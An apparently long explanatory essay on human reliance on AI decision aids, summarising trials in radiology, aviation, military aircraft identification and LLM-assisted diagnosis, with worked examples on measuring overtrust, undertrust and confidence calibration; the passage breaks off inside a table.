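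The possible gain also depends on how often the doctor and the system make different mistakes. If the doctor were right about only one of the system's ten errors, the pair could get at most 91 of the 100 cases right. Experts can misjudge this overlap. In a 2023 radiology experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same patient's case. This second error is similar to counting one radar reading twice in a fusion system.

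Recent trials with stronger models show several different outcomes:

- **The system alone did best.** In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.
- **Doctors improved, but did not beat the system.** Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of the model designed for collaboration. Doctors scored 85% when they saw its analysis first and 82% when they used it as a second opinion, compared with 75% without it. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the doctors who used it.
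- **The expert did better without the system.** In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools on projects they knew well. They believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those were early-2025 tools, and coding systems have improved greatly since.
- **Dividing up the cases worked well.** Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which published its final results in January 2026, used AI to score the mammograms of about half of its 106,000 women. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores and one read the rest, instead of two for every scan. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Screening caught 81% of cancers, compared with 74% under the usual method, with no more false alarms.

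The doctors' trials used written cases. Someone had already examined the patient and decided which findings to write down, so the model's high scores show skill at interpreting evidence, not gathering it. The same is true of a 2025 test on 304 difficult published cases, in which an AI system got 80% to 85.5% right and 21 doctors averaged 20%. Those doctors were generalists and, unlike in practice, could not look anything up or ask a colleague. Still, the gaps are too large to assume that a doctor's review will improve a strong model's diagnosis.

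An organisation can find out which performs best by giving the same cases to the experts alone, the system alone and both together. Many trials don't test the system alone. MASAI didn't, so it shows that the new arrangement is better than the old one, but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI. If the system alone does best, Margondai and colleagues recommend openly automating that part of the work and having people set the system's goals, handle exceptions and check its results. They warn that routine review by people who perform worse than the system can lower accuracy while reassuring everyone that a human is in control.

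### The argument from command intuition

Some military writers think accuracy is the wrong test for command. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) draw on the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp the truth of a confused situation at a glance. They think this ability grows through repeated independent judgement, so a commander who keeps deferring to a system will fail to develop it or will lose it. They add that commanders who use the same models will share the same blind spots, and that software can hide political choices from the people who answer for them. They do not want to ban AI from command, but they want officers to challenge it and be able to work without it.

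The claim about intuition is too general. Clausewitz described what successful commanders have, but commanders who lost may have felt just as certain. By Kahneman and Klein's test, an officer's sense that an aircraft is behaving oddly may deserve trust if he has practised with good feedback. His sense of how an enemy government will react in a year's time deserves very little trust, however experienced he is. A system may not predict that reaction much better, since the cues it would need don't exist.

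Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite a 2024 meta-analysis, apparently Vaccaro's, for the claim that combining people and AI stops being beneficial once people accept its output without checking. In the results that Margondai and colleagues report, the benefit depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger. When the system is clearly better, overruling it more often can make the results worse. Whether deferring to a system makes commanders lose their skill is a separate question.

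The point about shared blind spots is stronger. Suppose that officers on three ships each misjudge a certain kind of aircraft one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in 1,000 times. If they all defer to the same model, working from the same data and also wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong together one time in ten. Officers who trained at the same school share some errors too, so the real difference is smaller. But testing accuracy on one ship would not reveal the problem.

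A system's firing threshold can hide a political choice. Suppose a system fires when an incoming track is probably a missile. How probable it has to be depends on how bad each mistake is. If shooting down a friendly jet is as bad as letting a missile hit the ship, the system should fire when the probability is above 50%. If the missile hit is four times as bad, it should fire above 20%. Sensor data can't determine how much worse one mistake is than the other, so an engineer who sets the threshold is making a choice that belongs to the commander and the government, even if the system's probabilities are perfect.

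This is a reason for commanders to set and record the threshold, which they can do before a battle starts. It doesn't show that a person should approve each shot, particularly when there are only seconds to respond.

### A decision table

The table below lists five things to establish for each task and what each one suggests. The answers may differ between tasks, even within a single system. For example, a system might interpret radar data by itself but only advise on whether to fire.

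| Question | Inform | Advise | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How regular are the cues?** | Good cues, many of which the system cannot sense | Good cues, most of which the system can sense | Weak cues that need consistent weighting, or cues so regular that people fail only through lapses |
| **What feedback is there?** | Experts quickly learn whether they were right, but there are few recorded cases to build on | Experts get good feedback, and there are enough recorded cases to test the system | Experts rarely learn whether they were right, but there are many similar cases with known outcomes |
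| **Who is more accurate on the same cases?** | The expert, clearly | Neither by much, and they make different mistakes | The system, and experts who overrule it usually make the result worse |
| **How much time is there?** | Enough to weigh the evidence | Enough to check one recommendation | Too little for a useful check |
| **What does a failure cost?** | A wrong action is severe and irreversible, and an expert could prevent it | A wrong action is serious, but people can stop or correct it | A wrong action is minor or reversible, or delay would do more harm |

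Whether the system or the expert is more accurate should usually carry the most weight, provided that they were compared on realistic cases. Regular cues and good feedback help predict which will be more accurate, so they matter most before anyone has made that comparison. Any assessment of the harm from failure should include the possibility that the system breaks down. If people will have to take over when it does, that is a reason to leave some decisions to them even when the system is slightly better.

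When the answers conflict, splitting the task by situation often helps. The Patriot batteries in 2003 had very little time, which favours letting the system decide, but a wrong shot was irreversible. Automatic fire may be the best choice during a heavy missile attack in airspace closed to friendly aircraft. When there are thousands of friendly flights overhead and few missiles, the same system should only advise, and crews need the radios and the time to check its advice.

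## Measuring whether experts trust a system too much or too little

How often users override a system's advice is easy to count, because most systems log both the advice and what the user did, but the rate is hard to interpret. A very low rate could mean that users accept everything without thinking, that the advice is good, or that the cases are easy. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that a low rate may also mean the workflow gives doctors no chance to disagree, and that a high rate may only mean they are tired of alerts. To tell overtrust from good judgement, a tester needs to know the right answer and what the expert would have said without the advice.

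### Recording answers before and after the advice

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers, from the conditions in which people will use the system.
2. Ask the expert to answer each case alone, and record the answer.
3. Show the system's advice.
4. Record the expert's final answer.
5. Take the cases where the first answer and the advice differed, and work out how often the expert adopted the advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

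The measure excludes cases in which the expert already agreed with the system, because she would usually give the same final answer whether or not she trusted it.

Suppose an expert must classify 1,000 aircraft as friend or enemy. Working alone, she is right in 800 cases, and the system is right in 880. They disagree in 200 cases, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time. The system is right in 140 of these cases and the expert in 60. They agree in the other 800 cases, where both are right in 740 and both are wrong in 60.

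After seeing the advice, the expert does the following in the 200 disagreements:

| | System right (140) | System wrong (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the advice | 98 | 30 |
| Keeps her own answer | 42 | 30 |

Her final score is 740 + 98 + 30 = 868, which is better than she did alone but worse than the system's 880. She would have scored 940 if she had followed all the right advice and none of the wrong advice.

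She adopted half of the system's wrong advice, which is overtrust, and rejected 30% of its right advice, which is undertrust. She got 42 cases wrong through undertrust and 30 through overtrust, so a trainer who warned her only about overtrust would address only the smaller problem.

Cruder measures don't show this. Her final answers match the system's in 928 of the 1,000 cases, but that overstates her reliance, because in 800 of those she had the same answer before she saw the advice. When they disagreed, she adopted the advice 64% of the time and the system was right 70% of the time, so on average her reliance looks about right. But someone who adopted the advice in a random 64% of the disagreements would have scored about 851, so her ability to tell good advice from bad added only about 17 correct answers.

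The rate for wrong advice is usually the hardest to measure well. Here it comes from 60 cases, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. A test with 100 cases would include only about six disagreements in which the system was wrong. Researchers therefore often plant wrong advice, but this makes the system less accurate than in normal use, and participants who notice may trust it less than they would at work.

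Scoring also has to separate people who resist wrong advice from people whose answers it makes worse. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw a language model's output. When the output was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse. Unchanged and worse answers should be scored separately, because a doctor who keeps a right answer despite wrong advice has done well.

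Asking experts for an answer before showing them the system's advice may change how they respond to it, since they have already examined the case and may not want to back down. In daily use, the advice is often on the screen from the start. To test a system used that way, a tester can have the same people judge the same cases with and without it, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The tester can then measure how the system changes their accuracy, though it is harder to tell which individual answers changed because of the advice.

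### Errors of omission and rare targets

The before-and-after procedure works for errors of commission but not for errors of omission, where the expert has no recommendation to adopt or reject. If she has already searched the case for her first answer, the test also removes the risk that she won't search properly when the system flags nothing. A test for omission must include targets the system is known to miss and compare how many of them people find with the system on and off.

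*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten people who read mammograms for the UK's breast screening programme trusted AI too much. Half of them had at least 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The typical reader found 71% of these cancers without AI (about ten of the 14) and 39% with it (five or six).

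This is a large drop for experienced readers, but the AI may not have caused all of it. In another 14 cases, where the AI had marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. If they had been following its marks, they would have done worse with it. They may have become less willing to call any case suspicious in the second round, which would reduce both the cancers they found and their false alarms. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the cases again.

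Agreement with the system is an especially poor measure of trust when the target is rare. Breast screening finds around five or six cancers in every 1,000 women. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and that the system misses 12 of them. One radiologist finds all 12, while another accepts every all-clear and finds none. They give the same answers in every other case. Their rates of agreement with the system differ by only 0.12 percentage points, and so do their accuracy rates. Only a separate score for the cancers that the system missed shows that the second radiologist fails to find a fifth of all the cancers.

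When targets are rare, researchers usually add more of them to the test. In Taib and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the cases had cancer. But according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a list with more cancers than usual may unconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls something suspicious. A radiologist who finds cancer in two of every three scans has more reason to keep searching than one who finds it in one of 170. The rates from such a test may therefore not apply to ordinary work. Mixing a few known cases into the normal workload is slower but more realistic, and it requires safeguards so that nobody treats a patient because of them.

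### Cadets who identified aircraft

There is little direct evidence on how military personnel respond to wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received advice that the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

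They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

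These percentages are easy to misread because they pool trials with right and wrong advice. About half of the advice was right, and following it could not cause an error. Kahn and colleagues also built a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets still did better, but both estimates are more than twice the pooled percentages.

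The 45% figure may be a poor measure of undertrust. The paper describes it as the share of trials in which people rejected correct advice that contradicted them. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds, would produce about 524 trials, close to the paper's total of 516. The paper's trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

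The cadets were also better at the task than the civilians. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the source was an AI or a human made no clear difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. It was a sensible response to the description, but it could not make the cadets more accurate, because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description.

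This experiment does not establish that military training prevents overtrust. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and AI became much more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but deciding whether to believe an AI may well depend on experience with AI. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but in the statistical model this knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove that training explains the difference.

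More importantly, the cadets were not experts. They were about 23 years old on average and had learned the task a few minutes earlier. The experiment also did not test errors of omission.

### Aviators whose stated trust did not predict use

Questionnaires would be a much easier way to look for overtrust, but they may not predict what people do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators who had flown an average of about 2,200 hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and deal with communications, all at once. They could hand any of these tasks to an automatic system, and a prompt suggested this when their performance dropped. The automation was set to be 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate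 in the other two.

Before they started, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this system. Those who reported more general trust also reported more trust in the system. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they chose to use it, or whether they followed its prompts.

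The type of task mattered much more. The 17 aviators had 68 opportunities in total to hand over each task unprompted. They handed over resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

This supports the distinction between trust and reliance, but 17 people are too few to rule out a modest link between the two. It also doesn't show that the aviators relied on the automation too much. They used it about equally at 70% and 90% accuracy, which looks like poor calibration, but they had only a few minutes to notice the difference. They also scored higher when they used it more, so even the less accurate version may have been better than doing four tasks by hand. To find out whether they overtrusted the system, the researchers would have had to score what the aviators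 did when it was wrong.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists also saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

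Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the system's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

These figures show that wrong advice can sway experts, but they overstate the harm it does. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare the radiologists' results with readings done without AI. Suppose a radiologist would get 65% of the cases right alone, 80% with right advice and 46% with wrong advice. Right advice would raise her accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice would lower it by 19, so only 19 points of the 34-point gap would be harm from wrong advice.

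A newer trial with a language model has the same limitation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, a model that is now well behind the best. The other half could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model.

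The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The second group's advice was flawed in only three of its six cases. If the group did worse only on those three, it scored about 23 points lower on them, on average, than the first group did.

In the trial, doctors who had taken a course on AI were still misled by the AI's errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The researchers also compared bad advice only with good advice, so it is unclear how much worse the doctors did with bad advice than they would have done alone.

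Experts may overtrust advice from people as much as advice from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. The West Point cadets also responded similarly to both sources. A hospital that replaces a colleague's second opinion with an AI's may therefore not add a new kind of error.

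Trials that plant wrong advice are designed to find overtrust, so they don't measure how often doctors reject good advice. Undertrust may have been the larger problem in the 2024 trial in which doctors who could use GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test possible reasons for this, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

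### Whether experience protects

Experience seems to partly protect experts against wrong advice. In the 2023 experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

Two later studies found that experience protected more strongly against overtrust. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked a harmless spot. The inexperienced radiologists were certain that these spots were not aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings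 without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 either way.

The inexperienced group were too ready to believe the software's false alarms, but it also helped them. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The very experienced radiologists had less to gain, since they found 94% without it.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either fitted the description or was far off. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage trainees chose the right next step less often, with their rate falling from 77.3% to 45.3% of cases. The rate for advanced trainees hardly changed, from 90.7% to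 89.3%.

The advanced trainees were better than the early-stage trainees at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more sceptical of everything. When asked to rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, they typically gave correct estimates a 5 and incorrect ones a 1, while the early-stage trainees gave correct estimates a 4 and incorrect ones a 3. Telling good advice from bad is what raises the final score in the worked example.

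Both studies are small, with three radiologists at each level in one and ten trainees at each level in the other. The wrong risk estimates were also easy to catch, because they differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points and the description beside them contained the evidence against them. In real work, a wrong answer is often only slightly off.

Much of the difference between studies may come from how hard the advice is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. An experienced radiologist can see that a marked blood vessel is a normal loop, but a doctor may have to work through the whole case again to find the flaw in a plausible diagnosis from a language model.

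When the system misses something, experts have nothing to check, which may be why the screening readers, who typically had 14 years of experience, found so many fewer of the cancers the AI had missed. Many of the radiologists Kim and colleagues tested assumed that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have overlooked. The most experienced radiologists in the study were good at dismissing false alarms, but the study was not designed to test whether they would notice a miss.

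Experts also sometimes follow a system's advice without believing it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A hospital that measured only their actions would mistake this legal caution for overtrust. A tester can distinguish the two by asking experts what they believe as well as what they would do.

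### Why people stop checking

The main psychological explanation for these errors is about attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that automation bias depends on processes similar to those behind complacency, which sets in when other tasks compete with monitoring the automation. On this account, someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may have barely looked at the evidence, rather than weighed it and found the recommendation more convincing.

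The attention account helps explain why people may notice a smaller share of a system's failures when it fails less often. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and never misses an error. If the system is wrong in one case out of ten, finding an error takes about five minutes of checking on average. If it is wrong in one case out of 100, this takes 50 minutes. A busy person who checks dozens of cases and finds nothing will probably start spending the time on something else.

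Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported experimental evidence that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Varying accuracy may keep people alert because it reminds them that the system can fail.

A more reliable system can let fewer errors through even if its operator catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a system is right in 90% of 1,000 cases and its operator catches 70 of the 100 errors, so 30 get through. A better system is right in 99% of cases, and the operator catches only three of its ten errors, so seven get through. The detection rate falls from 70% to 30%, but missed errors fall by more than three-quarters. The better system would do more harm only if its missed errors were on average over four times as harmful. That could happen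 if it handles all the routine cases and fails only on the strangest and most dangerous ones.

Eye-tracking gives the attention account mixed support. When Taib and colleagues' readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed, their gaze settled on points in the image slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). The drop is in the expected direction, but at 6% it seems too small to explain why they found so many fewer cancers. They may have looked at the cancer but given it less weight because the AI had not marked it. In another eye-tracking study, announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), radiologists with AI devoted more of their attention to suspicious areas and detected breast cancer more accurately. Both results make sense if AI marks draw attention, which helps when the marks are right and hurts when the system has missed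 something.

A tester can check whether experts miss a system's errors because their attention is divided by giving them the same cases with and without a second task. If they catch the errors only without the second task, they have the necessary skill, and their workload probably explains the misses. If they miss the errors even without it, they may trust the system too much or lack the knowledge to recognize them.

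### When deferring is reasonable

Some people object that following a better system is rational, even though it sometimes leads to error. In the worked example, the expert would have got 880 cases right by adopting every recommendation, 12 more than she did. But she would also have followed all 60 pieces of wrong advice instead of 30, so a study that measured only this would find her twice as biased.

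If an expert cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, and the system is right in more than half of their disagreements, she gets the most cases right by always deferring. Experiments that report only how often people follow wrong advice therefore cannot show that those people were irrational. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had good reason to take the next ones seriously.

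But the argument fails if the expert can tell even roughly when the system is likely to be wrong. Suppose that 150 of the 200 disagreements occur in clear weather, where the system is right in 120, and 50 occur in rain, where it is right in only 20. An expert who defers in clear weather and trusts herself in rain will get 150 of the disagreements right and score 890, ten more than if she always deferred. She can do this without judging each recommendation on its merits, as long as she knows that the system does badly in rain.

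Deferring can also be wrong when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose all 200 disagreements are about whether to fire, with the system in favour and the expert against. She will fire wrongly 60 times if she always defers, and wrongly hold fire 140 times if she never does. She should defer only if firing wrongly is less than about 2.3 times as bad as wrongly holding fire.

The argument also depends on someone having measured the system's reliability where people use it. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time might notice the false alerts but would have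 trouble estimating how many cases the program had missed. Doctors who deferred to the program had no good evidence that it was more accurate than they were.

Even a well-tested system can become less reliable when the patients, equipment or software changes. If experts always defer to it, nobody can tell from their decisions whether this has happened. An organisation that wants experts to defer therefore still needs some independent judgements, for example from experts who assess a random sample of cases before they see the system's advice.

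## Correcting overtrust without causing undertrust

A remedy for overtrust can make decisions worse if it only makes people more sceptical. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft, the expert disagreed with the system in 200 cases. She adopted 98 of its 140 right recommendations and 30 of its 60 wrong ones, and scored 868. Suppose a warning leads her to reject a fifth of both the right and the wrong advice she would have adopted. She avoids six errors but makes about 20 new ones, so her score falls to 854. To raise her score, a remedy has to help her tell right advice from wrong.

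Vague wording seems to be a poor way to correct overtrust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept advice, but no more accurate.

### Showing the system's confidence case by case

A pilot who knows that a system is right 90% of the time still doesn't know which advice to reject. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter compared two groups of 15 instructor pilots who flew simulated approaches with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the software was overall, while the other also saw the software's current confidence and how it had changed over time. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

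*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar result from a recent trial of 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the doctors first saw the model's average accuracy on standard tests, and then a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

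That result pools right and wrong advice, so the doctors may have rejected some good recommendations too. The traffic light was based on the average of ratings from three models made by different developers. Those models were probably better at detecting the planted errors than mistakes that all language models tend to make.

Confidence figures did less well in a study of X-rays. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed radiographers and students either a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI or its diagnosis with a percentage. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, which is when users most need a confidence figure.

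Showing an AI's uncertainty adds little time to a review and may even shorten it. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors checked an AI's outlines of spinal tuberculosis on scans. Displaying the AI's uncertainty cut their average review time from 45 seconds to 39 and raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. Neither figure shows that they caught more errors, and faster reviews with more trust could equally be a sign of overtrust.

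A system could also hide any advice below a set level of confidence, as *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes for medical images. Doctors then don't have to check weak suggestions. But a doctor may assume that no advice means the system found nothing wrong, so the screen should show when the system has withheld advice.

### What a confidence figure must satisfy

A system's confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the cases it marks 80% are correct. The table shows what happens when they are not calibrated. It assumes an expert who, working alone, gets 75% of cases right regardless of how hard they are for the system, and who follows the system whenever it shows more than 75% confidence.

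| Cases | System is right | Calibrated display | Overconfident display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 95% | Shows 95%, she follows | Shows 99%, she follows |
| 300 harder | 80% | Shows 80%, she follows | Shows 95%, she follows |
| 200 hardest | 50% | Shows 50%, she decides herself | Shows 85%, she follows |
| **Right answers out of 1,000** | 815 for the system alone | 865 | 815 |

With the overconfident display, she does no better than someone who accepts everything. An underconfident system that showed 70%, 60% and 40% would do even more harm, because she would never follow it and would get 750 right.

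Calibrated confidence figures are necessary but not sufficient for deciding when to rely on a system. A system that is right in 815 of 1,000 cases would be perfectly calibrated if it showed 81.5% confidence for every case, but an expert could not use that figure to choose which cases to take on herself. The figures also have to differ between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong.

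When an expert disagrees with the system, she should treat its stated confidence as too high, because her disagreement is evidence against its answer. If each of the 300 cases marked 80% has two possible answers, and her errors are independent of the system's, then only the system is right in 60 cases and only she is right in 45. The system is thus right in 57% of their disagreements. She should still follow it, but the margin in its favor is much smaller than the displayed 80% implies.

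People often don't notice when an AI's displayed confidence is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say which city a photo showed. This was a laboratory task, not professional work. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Of those who saw the inflated figures, 26% recognised them as inflated. That group's accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points with the AI's help, compared with 11.9 for the group shown calibrated figures and 6.5 for the group shown figures that were too low.

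An organisation has to check the system's confidence figures itself, by grouping past cases by the confidence shown and counting how often the system was right in each group. A calibrated system will usually get between 72 and 88 right out of 100 cases marked 80%. A hundred such cases are therefore enough to show that a system is overconfident if it is really right 60% of the time, but not if it is right 75% of the time. The organisation needs to repeat the check after every software update.

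### Answering before seeing the advice

Experts who must commit to an answer before seeing the system's advice have to examine the case properly, and they can then compare the advice with their own answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime et al., 2025) reports experiments on skin diagnosis with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

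More deference is harmful only if the advice is worse than the judgement it replaces. Everett, Bunning and colleagues report in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that the 70 clinicians scored 85% overall when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when their own came first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9% better. The AI in that trial was more accurate than unaided clinicians, so anything that weakened its influence was likely to lower their scores.

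The clinicians who answered first still used the AI. Their scores on those decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw its analysis, and fell in 12. The balance was similar for residents reading X-rays in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*. After seeing the AI's output, they corrected a wrong first diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and changed a right one to a wrong one in 1.5%.

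Having experts answer before they see the system's output may not keep their judgment independent. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who brought their own hypotheses to the system and then revised them ended up closer to its answers than doctors who worked alongside it throughout. The two groups were similarly accurate, but the study had only 11 doctors, and all the trainees were in the second group.

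The clinician's answer can also influence the AI's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first were supposed to paste their answers into the AI, which was then meant to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation is counting her own opinion twice. The remedy is to give the system the case without her answer.

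Clinicians took an average of 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, up from about ten and a half minutes, but the difference could be due to chance. The extra time would be proportionally far greater in a job where each decision takes 20 seconds.

### Forced pauses and checks

A forced check interrupts someone who is about to accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples from medicine and aviation, including checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a rule requiring doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

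The evidence for such checks comes largely from people who are not experts. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, the checks reduced overreliance among crowd workers more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the most effective ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports positive results for forced checks but mixed results for interventions overall. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three checks failed to reduce bias among 373 participants. The checks failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

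Requiring experts to consider only why the advice might be wrong could also lead them to reject good advice. A fairer check requires them to give a reason whether they accept or reject the advice.

A 30-second check on each of 100 cases takes 50 minutes. If the expert has already answered, the system can prompt a check only when the two answers differ, which might be 20 cases and take ten minutes. But then nobody checks the cases where both give the same wrong answer, which happened 60 times in the example of 1,000 aircraft.

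### Explanations

Designers often add explanations so that experts can catch a system's mistakes. This works only if a flaw in the explanation is easier to see than a flaw in the answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different formats of AI advice. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible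 diagnoses gave no clear benefit.

| Output shown | Agreed with a right diagnosis | Agreed with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
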